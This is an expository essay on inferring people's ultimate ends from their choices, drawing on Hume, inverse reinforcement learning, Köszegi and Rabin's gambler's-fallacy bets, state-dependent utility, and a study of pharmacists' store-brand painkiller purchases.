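# Inferring what people ultimately want from what they choose

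## Ends, means and what a choice can show

What people choose depends on what they want, what they believe about their options, and how well they act on both. An observer who sees only the choices has to infer the rest. Economists do this when they estimate what consumers value, philosophers when they ask whether a policy leaves people better off by their own standards, and machine learning researchers when they build systems that learn their goals from human behavior. The inference is difficult because one choice fits many combinations of wants, beliefs and failings. For example, a person who chooses badly by her own standards can look exactly like a person with different standards.

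The philosopher David Hume provides a useful vocabulary for this problem in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. "This is an ultimate end," Hume writes, "and is never referred to any other object."

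### Ultimate ends and derivative desires

An ultimate end is something a person wants for its own sake, not as a way to get something else. A derivative desire is one a person has only because she believes its object leads to something else she wants. The man's wish to exercise derives from his wish for health, which derives from his hatred of pain, and his hatred of pain doesn't derive from any further desire.

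Hume gives the man a second set of answers. He may also want health because his work requires it, want the work because it brings in money, and want the money because it buys pleasure. In both accounts he exercises for his health, so a neighbour who watches him set out each morning cannot tell which set of reasons he is acting on, or what mixture of the two. His conduct would differ between them if his circumstances changed. Suppose he inherits a fortune. He no longer has a reason to exercise if he wanted health only so that he could work for money, but he still has one if he dreads sickness.

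Hume argues that such chains must end somewhere. Each reason for wanting a thing refers to another thing the person wants. If every want needed such a reason, the reasons would go on forever, which Hume holds to be impossible. So a person must want something for its own sake, because of what he calls its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection". He does not consider circular chains, like that of a man who wants health in order to work and work in order to stay healthy. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only that there are ultimate ends and gives no method for finding out which ones a given person has.

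Francis Hutcheson, an older philosopher whom Hume followed on this point, had already made the argument in 1728, in his *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*. He made it while discussing "exciting reasons", the reasons that move someone to act. Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, counts that discussion among the most often cited parts of the book. In the central passage, which Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Hutcheson asks whether any exciting reason comes before all our ends and moves us to adopt one of them. He answers, crediting Aristotle, that people desire some ends without a view to anything else. On his account, we may call a subordinate end reasonable because truths about the world can show that it leads to an ultimate end, or leads there better than some alternative. Asking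 for an exciting reason behind the ultimate end itself supposes an infinite series. Piper stresses that Hutcheson denies only that rational considerations supply people's motives for pursuing their final ends, not that people have such motives.

In the second appendix to the same book, Hume rejects the view that people ultimately want only to gain pleasure or avoid pain, although both chains in the conversation end there. He points out that a man without vanity takes no delight in praise, and a man without ambition gets no enjoyment from power. A person must first want praise or power for its own sake before getting it can please him, and before he can also pursue it as a part of his own happiness. Hume sees no reason why the desire for another person's good should not work in the same way, and he observes that people bent on revenge will knowingly neglect their ease, interest and safety.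 Millican, in *Hume*, reads these passages as a rejection of psychological egoism, the doctrine that everyone always acts for their own benefit, though he thinks it arguable that Hume began as an egoist.

On Hume's view, an observer cannot assume that everyone's ultimate ends are pleasure and the absence of pain and then treat every departure from those ends as a mistake. A runner who trains through an injury may be mistaken about her health, or she may want to win more than she wants to be comfortable.

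### Mistaken passions and weak ones

Derivative desires depend on beliefs, so they can be mistaken when the beliefs are false. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume describes how such desires form. When a person expects pain or pleasure from an object, she feels an aversion or an attraction to it, and the feeling spreads to whatever she takes to be the object's causes and effects. She traces these connections by reasoning, so if she reasons differently she will act differently, but her motive comes from the original feeling. Someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect gains no motive from learning that one produces the other.

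Hume therefore allows only two senses in which a passion can be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a man exercises because he fears a heart disease he does not have. Or, in acting on the passion, he may choose means that cannot achieve his end, as when he relies on a tonic that has no effect on the heart. Hume adds that even then, strictly speaking, the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion. For the purpose of inferring ends from choices, a mistaken belief is a false belief about the options or their consequences that leads a person to choose badly by her own ends. Both of Hume's cases fit this definition.

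On this account, one can test which desires depend on a belief by correcting the belief and seeing which desires disappear. Hume may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but once he is convinced that it is not, the longing stops. Similarly, a person who wills an action only as a means becomes indifferent to it as soon as she discovers that it does not produce the effect. The test is reliable only when the desire rested on that belief alone. If the man has come to enjoy running, he may keep running after hearing that it does nothing for his heart, and this does not show that he disbelieved the news.

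Hume says that when a passion involves neither error, the understanding cannot justify or condemn it. His best-known example is a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Hume holds that this preference is not contrary to reason. Philosophers still dispute his view that reason cannot criticize ultimate ends. A less famous example from the same paragraph bears more directly on inference from choice. Hume writes that it is no more contrary to reason for someone to prefer what he acknowledges to be his lesser good. Such a person has made no mistake about the facts or the means, yet he does not do what he thinks best for himself.

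Hume divides the passions into calm and violent ones. Calm passions include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good. They stir so little emotion that people mistake them for reason, and we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Violent passions, such as sudden resentment or the fear of an immediate threat, stir emotion that is easy to notice. Both kinds act on the will, and when they conflict, either may prevail, depending on the person's character and present mood. Strength of mind, for Hume, is "the prevalence of the calm passions above the violent", and nobody has it all the time.

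A calm passion can still be a strong one, as Hume argues in *Of the causes of the violent passions*, the next section of the *Treatise*. A passion is violent to the extent that it disturbs a person, and strong to the extent that it governs what she does. One that has become a settled principle of action usually causes no agitation, because habit has already removed whatever opposed it. A man who has exercised every morning for thirty years may feel nothing as he laces his shoes. Hume also connects violence with distance, since the same good excites a violent passion when it is near and only a calm one when it is remote. For a man of forty on a wet evening, a warm room is near and good health at seventy is remote. Hume advises that anyone who wants to push a man into action will generally do better to work on his violent passions, by placing the object where it will excite them.

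This account describes weak motivation, in which an end moves a person to act less than their own valuation of it would warrant. Hume does not use the phrase and would not call the condition irrational, but he does distinguish what a person acknowledges as the greater good from what moves them to act, which is all the definition requires. The account also raises a difficulty for inferring ends from behaviour. If we know calm passions chiefly by their effects, then a man's calm love of health has no effects on the evenings when he stays on the sofa instead of exercising. An observer will need other evidence that he has it, such as the gym membership he pays for or his complaints about himself. Hume himself attributed the great difficulty of judging people's actions and resolutions to variations in their temper. He repeated the remark in his *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), where it concerns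 predicting their future actions.

It is debatable how much of this Hume stood by. Late in life he disowned the *Treatise* and asked readers to judge him by the later works. L. A. Selby-Bigge, in his introduction to Hume's *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals*, sided with those who judge him by the *Treatise* anyway. Millican takes the later works more seriously. He thinks readers have made far too much of the line that reason is the "slave of the passions", which they commonly take to mean that reason has no power over conduct. On his reading, Hume never held that beliefs cannot cause actions, because Hume thought the belief that something will bring pleasure or pain was a chief cause of what we do. Millican notes that Hume left out of the later works his argument that passions, unlike beliefs, cannot be true or false, and he suspects that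 Hume had seen its problems. An observer of choices does not need that argument. Hume kept the chain from exercise to pain in the *Enquiry* and the passage on strength of mind in the *Dissertation*.

### Three diagnoses of a man who stays at home

In a variant of the example, the man used to exercise most evenings but has stopped. One explanation is that he read an article saying exercise does nothing for health, and he mistakenly believes it. In that case, he still hates sickness as much as ever, and he would start exercising again if someone persuaded him that the article was wrong.

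Or he knows that exercise would do him good, and he cares about that, but when evening comes he can't bring himself to go. For months he has been meaning to start again. His trouble is weak motivation, and he would learn nothing new from a lecture on the benefits of exercise.

Another possibility is that his ends are different and he does not care much about his health. In that case, he has the facts right and reads because he would rather do that. He has made no mistake by his own standards, even if his doctor disagrees with them.

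In each case, the neighbour at the window sees a man who no longer leaves the house at seven, but what the neighbour should do about it, if anything, depends on the reason. The mistaken man could use better information. The weakly motivated man might welcome a friend who calls for him at the door, or a deposit that he forfeits if he doesn't go. The man who does not care would find both a nuisance, and treating him as ignorant or weak would be wrong and insulting.

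Hume gives a more violent pair of examples with the same structure. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, while Nero knew every relevant fact when he had his mother Agrippina killed. Both men killed a parent, but Hume uses the difference in what they knew to distinguish a mistake of fact from a mistake of right. His account of Nero also shows how hard it is to tell a weak motive from an absent one. He first writes that revenge, fear or interest prevailed in Nero over the sentiments of duty and humanity, which suggests that Nero had those sentiments but they were outweighed. A few lines later he describes Nero as hardened against them, which suggests that by then Nero hardly had them. Although Hume knew the outcome and much of the history, his account is consistent with either explanation.

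An observer could ask the man at home for his reasons, as Hume asks the man who exercises, but this depends on the man knowing his reasons and reporting them honestly. The man who does not care about health may say that he is too busy, and the man who cannot get himself out of the chair may have convinced himself that the article is right. An observer should still consider their answers, but these are a different kind of evidence from choices, and several influential methods try to do without them.

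### Preferences, welfare and rewards

The best known of these methods is revealed preference, which economists use to infer how a person ranks options from her choices. If she could have had either tea or coffee and took the tea, the observer records that she prefers tea. After enough choices, he can rank her options and predict what she will take when the prices or the menu change. The method requires no theory of what goes on in her mind. Applied to the man at home, it shows that he prefers staying in to going out. All three diagnoses are compatible with that result if "prefers" means only that he chooses one over the other, but problems arise when someone takes it to mean more.

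On a preference account of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. If choices reveal preferences, then they also measure welfare, and all three men are better off at home, since that is what each of them chose. Few people would accept this about the man who believes the article. Many defenders of the account reply that only informed preferences count, meaning those a person would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. But then welfare can't be inferred from choices alone, because one also has to know which choices were uninformed.

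*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists have developed for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. One practical example concerns Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for anyone to observe what happened when it fell, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded, and then computed what those drivers would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher one on fuel could raise the welfare of most citizens, bring in more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The conclusion about welfare depends on the assumption that the drivers' choices expressed what they wanted.

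In machine learning, the corresponding project is reward learning, which means inferring from behaviour or feedback the reward function that a person's conduct serves. Rawat and Rust explain that it is needed because nobody knows how to write down a score for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, whereas a programmer can easily score chess as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, is the version of reward learning that watches people do a task and works out which score would make sense of their behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

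These methods share a small set of terms, and the man at home can illustrate them.

- A **state** is the situation in which a person finds himself. For the man this might be a wet Tuesday evening and his present fitness.
- An **action** is something he can do in that state, such as going to the gym or staying in.
- A **reward function** is a numerical score for states and actions that stands for what he wants.
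- A **policy** is a rule that says what he does in each situation, or how likely he is to do each thing he could do.
- A **planner** is whatever turns his reward function into a policy, including all his errors and biases.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the rewards the person can expect later as a result, usually discounted for delay. Expected rewards depend on beliefs, so the value he assigns to an evening at the gym depends on what he thinks exercise does. A perfect planner would have true beliefs and always take the action with the highest value. The observer sees only some of the behavior that the policy produces, and has to work out what in it comes from the reward function and what comes from the planner.

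### A formula for noisy choice

Real people do not do the same thing every time, and a model that allows only the best action cannot explain the evening when the man went after all. The standard remedy is to make choice a matter of probability. The probability of choosing an action a is proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

The probability of choosing action a is exp(β · value of a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the available actions. The constant β, called the rationality coefficient, measures how reliably the modelled person picks the option of higher value. When β is zero, he chooses at random, and as β grows, he comes closer to taking the best option every time. Rawat and Rust write the formula with a noise scale σ, which is 1/β, and use β for the discount on later rewards.

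Suppose an evening at the gym takes the man 2 units of effort, staying in has value 0, and β is 1. Exercise in fact has a 0.5 chance of preserving his health. The gym's pull on him equals the value he puts on health, times the chance he thinks exercise has of preserving it, times the weight he gives this distant benefit on the night. A weight of 1 means the benefit moves him as much as his own valuation warrants. The formula takes the pull minus the effort and gives the share of evenings on which he goes.

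| | Value he puts on health | Chance he gives exercise of preserving it | Weight on the night | Net value of going | Share of evenings he goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps exercising | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Mistaken belief | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| Weak motivation | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1 | 27% |
| Cares little for health | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 27% |

For the last three men the calculation is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(0)), or about 0.27. Each differs from the man who keeps exercising in only one number, and all three have the same attendance. The mistaken man and the weakly motivated man share a reward function with the man who keeps exercising but have faulty planners, while the man who cares little has a different reward function and a sound planner. The value of health is therefore not identifiable from these data, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not reveal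 it. Several reward functions can account for the same observed behaviour, which Rawat and Rust describe as a basic challenge for both of the fields they survey.

Random error alone cannot turn the top row into any of the three lower ones. If β falls from 1 towards 0, the man who keeps exercising goes less often, but with two options his attendance never drops below half. β covers slips in either direction, but the errors caused by the false belief and the weak motive always push the same way. So an observer who assumes true beliefs, full weight and a β of 1 will infer that each of the three absent men values health at 2, which is right for only one of them. The inferred value also depends on the assumed β. With a β of 2, the same attendance implies a value of 3, and with a β of 0.5 it implies that the man places no value on health.

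Researchers also disagree about what the noise represents. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually treat it as something the person knows and the observer does not. For example, the man stayed in on Tuesday because his knee hurt, and given the knee he chose correctly. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the same formula by giving the modelled person a direct preference for varying what he does, but Rawat and Rust say they do not see why anyone should have such a preference. A third derivation attributes the noise to the cost of gathering information. All three give the same probabilities. Under the economists' reading, however, a low β does not indicate poor choices, and an observer would be wrong to count the missed Tuesday as a lapse.

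Attendance under a single set of circumstances therefore does not separate the diagnoses, but changing the circumstances might. If all three absent men are given sound evidence about exercise, so that each believes in the 0.5 chance, the mistaken man's attendance rises to 95 per cent while the other two carry on as before. To separate the other two, an experimenter could ask them to commit a week ahead, when the warm room is as remote as the health benefit. If distance restores the full weight of health, the weakly motivated man will sign up 95 per cent of the time, and the man who cares little about health will not.

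These inferences rely on assumptions. In the first experiment, the observer had to assume that the men believed the evidence and that it did not change what they care about, because a man who distrusts the study behaves just like a man who does not care. The second inference requires a stronger assumption, that the choice a man makes a week ahead expresses what he values and the choice he makes on the night is a lapse. Someone could argue instead that at a week's distance he forgets how much he dislikes the gym, so the evening choice is better informed. His behaviour is the same under both descriptions, so it cannot establish which is right. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as an error or an end.

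The man at home is an artificial case, with numbers chosen so that all three diagnoses fit his choice. Real choices are more varied, and an observer can also consider prices, side remarks, second thoughts and other people's choices. How far can this evidence support one diagnosis over the other two, and what must the observer assume for it to do so?

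## False belief or odd taste in a gambler's bets

Of the three diagnoses, a mistaken belief is the easiest to establish when the observer knows the truth. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, therefore start from a coin toss, where nobody disputes the odds. They replace economists' usual assumption that people choose correctly with a few other assumptions, and argue that an observer can then infer both a person's preferences and her mistakes from her behaviour.

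### Bets on the next flip

Karni's *States of nature and the nature of states* (2017) credits Borel and Ramsey with proposing, in the 1920s, that the odds a person will accept on an event show how likely she thinks it is. In Köszegi and Rabin's simplest example, a woman can bet on the next flip of a fair coin. A correct bet on tails wins her a dollar with probability 0.45, and a correct bet on heads wins it with probability 0.55. If she thinks the two sides equally likely, she will pick heads. If she picks tails, she must think the chance of tails is at least 0.55, because otherwise heads would give her a better chance of the dollar.

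To find her exact belief, the experimenter asks her to name a cutoff q between 0 and 1 for betting on tails. He then draws a number r at random from the same range. If r is below q, she gets a bet on tails, which pays a dollar with probability 1 − r if tails comes up. Otherwise she gets a bet on heads, which pays a dollar with probability r if heads comes up. Let p be the chance she gives tails. As she sees it, the first bet wins with probability p(1 − r) and the second with probability (1 − p)r. The difference between them is p − r, so she prefers the bet on tails whenever r is below p. To be sure of getting the better bet whatever r is, she must name her true belief, q = p. Since the prize is always one dollar and only its probability varies, her attitude to risk makes no difference.

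Köszegi and Rabin imagine that she answers 0.5 when she has seen no flips, 0.55 after six heads in a row, and 0.45 after six tails. Real gamblers show the same tendency. Croson and Sundali, who studied roulette players in a casino, reported in 2005 that over 65 per cent bet against a colour that had just come up five times running.

The observer interprets her answers in three steps. First, he makes minimal assumptions about what she wants, here that she prefers a higher chance of a dollar to a lower one and that a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands. Second, he compares the beliefs he has inferred with the true odds, which are always 0.5. If they differ, he must either conclude that she is mistaken or give up an assumption about her preferences. Giving one up would mean supposing that she especially likes winning money on tails after six heads and on heads after six tails,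 but has no such preference when she has seen no flips. Köszegi and Rabin call these preferences "wacky" and conclude instead that she is mistaken. Third, he writes a general theory of her preferences and mistakes that also covers as many other situations as possible.

The theory they choose is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the other is due. Rabin had already modelled it formally, with a person who treats flips as balls drawn from an urn and not put back. An urn of 66 balls, half marked heads and half tails, would produce all three of the woman's answers. After six heads, for example, 33 of the remaining 60 balls are tails, which gives 0.55. The same urn predicts that she will answer about 0.52 after three heads, which the observer can check. A taste for betting on a change yields no such prediction unless someone adds it separately. Rao and Hastie (2023),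 in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, reviewed rival explanations of how people judge such sequences and also favoured one based on Rabin's model.

### From the error to the taste

Once the observer has a theory of the error, he can use it to infer preferences he does not already know. Suppose that after six heads, the woman prefers a bet that gives her blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads to the reverse bet. After six tails she prefers the reverse bet, and when she has seen no flips she is indifferent between the two.

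The observer learns nothing about her taste in fruit if he thinks she simply likes betting on a change, but he can work it out if he thinks she believes in the gambler's fallacy. After six heads, she prefers the arrangement that she thinks gives her a 0.55 chance of blueberries over the one she thinks gives her 0.45. After six tails, she again picks the arrangement she thinks is more likely to bring blueberries, so she must like them more than huckleberries. Her choices reveal this preference even though her actual chance of getting blueberries is one half whichever arrangement she picks.

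Köszegi and Rabin make the same argument about money with two people, Fiona and Giles. Giles values each bet by averaging the square roots of what it pays on heads and on tails, giving each equal weight. Fiona does the same until she sees a run. After six heads in a row, she changes the weights to 0.45 for heads and 0.55 for tails. She then prefers a bet that pays $16 on heads and $25 on tails to one that pays $26 on heads and $16 on tails, although the second bet is the first one reversed with a dollar added to the larger payoff. Someone who assumed that Fiona makes no mistakes would find her choices erratic. Once we account for the gambler's fallacy, her preferences over money are as orderly as Giles's, leaving aside whether their shared caution about risk is itself an error.

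The observer can then judge a bettor's welfare by her own preferences even where she would choose differently. Köszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) describes a bettor who has seen coin A land heads three times. She chooses a bet paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails, which costs her $2.50 on average. With a fresh coin B she would choose the better bet, so she would gain from moving to coin B even if each of its bets paid a dollar less on one side. But if she could pick the coin, she might pick A, because its bets pay more and she thinks she can predict it.

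### When a dollar is worth more on tails

All these results assume that the value of money does not depend on how the coin lands. In the standard theory, a person values a bet by multiplying the chance of each outcome by how much she values what she would get, and adding the products. Her choices depend only on these products. The table shows two people who bet on the same coin.

| | Tails: chance × value of a dollar | Heads: chance × value of a dollar |
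|---|---|---|
| Thinks tails likelier, values all dollars equally | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| Thinks the coin fair, values dollars more on tails | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

They will make the same choice from any set of bets on this coin. Economists say the second person has state-dependent utility, because the value of money to her depends on which state of the world occurs. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the general result. If a person's beliefs rule nothing out, we can replace them with any other beliefs that rule nothing out and rescale the value of outcomes in each state so that every choice stays the same.

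The woman who has seen six heads could know that the coin is fair but value a dollar at 1.1 on tails and 0.9 on heads, in which case she is making no mistake. No further bets on the coin could rule out this explanation, and the observer rejects it because it is implausible. The claim that money is worth the same on heads and tails is therefore a normative assumption.

The assumption is hard to doubt for a coin toss, but people care about the outcomes of some other events for their own sake. The best-known example comes from Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Savage had shown in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities from his choices if those choices meet certain conditions. Aumann described a man whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. The man's bets on the outcome depend both on how likely he thinks she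 is to survive and on how much he would value money without her.

Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers several ways the husband might react to his wife's death. One husband would become more cautious with money. His bets at different stakes imply contradictory beliefs, so an observer can tell that something is wrong. A second would enjoy everything half as much. If he thinks the operation has an even chance of success, he will bet as though the chance were two in three. A third would no longer care about money, so he will bet as though his wife were certain to live. The last two husbands meet all of Savage's conditions, so the observer cannot tell from their choices that he has misread them.

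Savage replied that Aumann had misdescribed the options, and that the husband is choosing among outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" rather than sums of money. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require the husband to rank impossible bets, including one that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Savage admitted that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

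Köszegi and Rabin accept that their method does not work when the person already has a stake in the event. An investor who owns shares will be poorer if the market falls, and will probably value an extra dollar more in that case, so a bet on a fall does not show that she expects one. They cite evidence that small investors lose much of their returns by trading too often, and suggest using bets to test whether these investors misjudge the shares they buy or just enjoy trading. The same problem limits this test, because the investors own the shares they would be betting on.

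### Attempts at repair

Several economists have tried to recover beliefs without assuming that money has the same value in every state. In *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, Drèze considers people who can influence the events they bet on, like an archer betting on his own shot. The archer chooses a bet and, unobserved, how hard to try. He wants to know before he shoots which bet he holds, so Drèze drops the usual assumption that people do not care when they find this out. This approach helps little with the husband, who cannot affect the operation. Baccelli (2019) argues in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that even when people can influence events, their influence is not generally enough to reveal their beliefs.

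Karni and Schmeidler instead ask the person to rank imaginary lotteries that fix the chance of each state as well as the prizes. As Baccelli explains, the husband does not need his own beliefs to compare these lotteries, because each one fixes his wife's chance of survival. His answers show what money is worth to him in each case. If a dollar is worth half as much to him after her death, the observer can correct for this and recover his belief that the chances are even. However, the husband can never actually choose between a 90 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of his wife surviving. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices.

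Tsakas proposes asking about a related event instead. In his version, a husband is paralysed and the observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover. The husband enters a drug trial that gives him either the drug or a placebo, with equal chance. The observer asks her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not. If she answers 0.8 and 0.4, these average to the known 0.5 only if she gives recovery a chance of 0.25. She therefore gives a chance of 0.05 (0.25 × 0.2) to his both getting the placebo and recovering. Since he has a 0.5 chance of getting the placebo, she must think his chance of recovery without the drug is 0.1.

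The method still requires the assumption that, once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she does not care which treatment he had. Tsakas acknowledges this and argues that the assumption is much easier to defend than the claim that money means the same to her whether or not he recovers.

### Cake, death and the standard method

Köszegi and Rabin argue that economists cannot avoid the problem by setting aside theories of mistakes and assuming that people choose well. They imagine a perfectly rational person who always picks cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were imposed on her with no alternative, because her welfare depends on what she could have chosen as well as on what she gets.

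Letting her choose between having only death available and having both death and cake available does not help, because she can still avoid death by choosing the second. She most wants to have no way out, which no choice can give her. To conclude that she is better off with cake, an economist must assume that her welfare does not depend on the options she turned down.

Less extreme cases raise the same difficulty. A person who shares whenever she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and be happier without the opportunity. Köszegi and Rabin add that a rational model can reproduce any behaviour that a theory of mistakes explains, and that its conclusions about welfare can be the same as the theory's or the opposite. A related result holds for observers who know nothing about how a person turns her goals into choices.

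This argument shows that both methods need assumptions we cannot test by observing choices, but not that those assumptions are equally safe. Few people would question that imposing death on the woman who picks cake would be bad for her. Whether a particular investor is mistaken or enjoys trading is much more open to dispute.

People can also disagree about which mistake a person has made. Köszegi and Rabin extend their method to people's predictions of their own choices by letting them attach a small payment to the option they expect to choose later. If a woman attaches it to exercise and then always watches television, she was wrong about what she would do. But if she exercises a quarter of the time, she may have put the payment there to encourage herself, and Köszegi and Rabin know of no way to recover what she believed.

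They also describe a pregnant woman who expects to give birth without anaesthetics, and would choose that now, but asks for them during labour. As with the man who signs up for the gym a week ahead, it is unclear which choice to trust. She may have underestimated the pain beforehand, or she may have given in to it while still endorsing her earlier choice.

### Asking people what they believe

An observer could also ask people what they think the chances are and combine their answers with their choices, as the economist Charles Manski has long recommended. If the woman who has seen six heads says that tails now has a 55 per cent chance, her answer is evidence that she believes the gambler's fallacy. If she says that the coin is fair and she just likes winning on tails after a run of heads, an odd taste becomes a more credible explanation for her bet.

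We could also ask the man who stays at home how likely exercise is to preserve his health. If he answers correctly, we can rule out a mistaken belief, but we still cannot tell whether his motivation is weak or he is indifferent to his health.

Economists have often preferred bets to stated beliefs because, as Baccelli notes, bets show the beliefs a person is prepared to act on. One compromise is to pay people according to how accurate their stated probabilities are. Tsakas shows that this brings back the problem of telling beliefs from tastes. Under the most common payment rule, a wife who thinks recovery and paralysis equally likely, but values money twice as much if her husband recovers, does best by reporting a two in three chance of recovery.

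Tsakas cites work by Adeline Delavande that combines women's choices of contraceptive with their own estimates of their chance of becoming pregnant. From the choices alone, an observer cannot tell whether a woman who uses a less effective method overestimates how well it works or would not much mind a pregnancy. Her estimate allows the observer to infer how much she minds. But she has a stake in the outcome, so paying her for accuracy could distort her answer. Without payment, the observer has to rely on her being candid.

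## Brand-name painkillers and what informed shoppers buy

An observer can look at what well-informed people choose instead of asking people what they believe. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 tablets of its own aspirin, which had the same active ingredient, dose and directions. A shopper who paid the extra $4.30 may have thought that Bayer worked better, or she may have known that the pills were equivalent and liked the familiar box. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) tries to separate these explanations by comparing ordinary shoppers with pharmacists and doctors.

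### What pharmacists buy

The market research company Nielsen runs a panel whose members scan the barcodes of the packaged goods they buy. Bronnenberg and colleagues used its records for 125,114 American households from 2004 to 2011. They also surveyed panel members about their occupations and asked them to pick the active ingredients of five brands of headache remedy from a list. The average respondent got 59 per cent right, nurses 85 per cent, pharmacists 89 per cent and doctors 90 per cent.

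The researchers matched each branded remedy with store brands that had the same ingredient, form and strength. They kept only purchases from chains where panel members had bought both kinds in the same quarter, so a cheaper equivalent was probably on the shelf. On average, a store-brand pill cost 40 per cent as much as a branded one. The average household still chose the branded version for 26 per cent of its headache pills, compared with about 9 per cent in households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping.

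Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge, so the researchers adjusted for income, age, race, household composition and home ownership, and compared purchases in the same chain, region and quarter. Pharmacists and doctors were still 15 percentage points more likely than people outside health care to pick the store brand, and other health workers were 8 points more likely. Free samples at work do not seem to explain the result, because the gap for pharmacists and doctors was 14 points even among shoppers not currently employed.

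Shoppers who could name all five ingredients were also 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than those who could name none. This is weaker evidence than the pharmacists' purchases, because thrifty people may read labels to save money, while a preference for cheap aspirin is less likely to lead someone to become a pharmacist.

Bronnenberg and colleagues interpret these figures with a simple model. A shopper buys the brand if the extra value she thinks it has, v, is at least the extra price, p. If she were fully informed, she would buy it only if its true extra value to her, t, were at least p. Suppose she thinks Bayer is worth $5 more to her than the CVS aspirin, but it is worth only $1 more. She pays an extra $4.30 for $1 of extra value, so she would be $3.30 better off if she switched.

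An observer can estimate v by changing the price and seeing when the shopper switches, but cannot estimate t this way. The researchers therefore infer t from the experts' choices, assuming that the brand's true value is the same for informed and uninformed shoppers. They do not assume that this value is zero, since a brand may offer reliability or comfort. If pharmacists bought Bayer more often than other people did, the same method would imply that ordinary shoppers buy too little of it.

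### Do experts have different tastes?

This assumption could be wrong. A familiar box may comfort a customer with a headache but not a pharmacist who handles medicines all day. The customer would then be getting something she wants for her $4.30, and the pharmacist's choice would not show that the customer had made a mistake.

One check is whether experts also buy store brands outside their own field. The researchers compared purchases of headache remedies with those of salt, sugar and baking soda, whose brands also differ little. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely each group was to buy the store brand than similar shoppers outside its field.

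| Main shopper's occupation | Headache remedies | Salt, sugar and baking soda |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist or doctor | 15 | 0 |
| Other health worker | 8 | 1 |
| Chef | 11 | 12 |
| Other food preparer | 1 | 2 |

If pharmacists and doctors were simply thriftier or indifferent to brands, they should also buy more store-brand sugar, but they do not. Chefs' choices are harder to explain, because chefs also buy more store-brand painkillers. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the chefs' knowledge carries over from food to medicine, but a general dislike of paying for brands would produce the same result.

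The researchers repeated the comparison using only shoppers who knew all five ingredients and fully agreed that store brands were "just as safe". Among them, the effect of being a pharmacist or doctor fell from 15 points to 3, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. If pharmacists and doctors had unusual tastes in painkillers, the gap should have remained among equally informed shoppers. This is good evidence that knowledge explains most of the gap, but it is not conclusive, because people who already prefer store brands may be more inclined to call them safe.

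Being a chef made little difference to most other food and drink purchases. Across 241 categories, it reduced the chance of buying the national brand by an average of 2 per cent. Judged by what informed shoppers choose, then, most people who pay more for a branded cereal or soft drink are not making a mistake.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if everyone bought headache remedies as pharmacists and doctors do, with prices unchanged. Spending would fall by 13.5 per cent, but the gain in shoppers' welfare would equal only 3.8 per cent of their original spending. The gain is smaller than the saving because, in the model, people get some real value from the brand, which they lose when they switch. These figures depend heavily on how the model represents tastes, and Bronnenberg and colleagues present them as illustrations.

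The model also leaves out placebo effects. If a shopper's belief in Bayer gives her $6 worth of extra relief, she gains $1.70 by paying $4.30 for it, and she would lose that gain if someone convinced her the pills were the same. A pharmacist's choices cannot reveal this benefit, because the pharmacist lacks the belief that produces it.

### Telling shoppers what a light bulb costs to run

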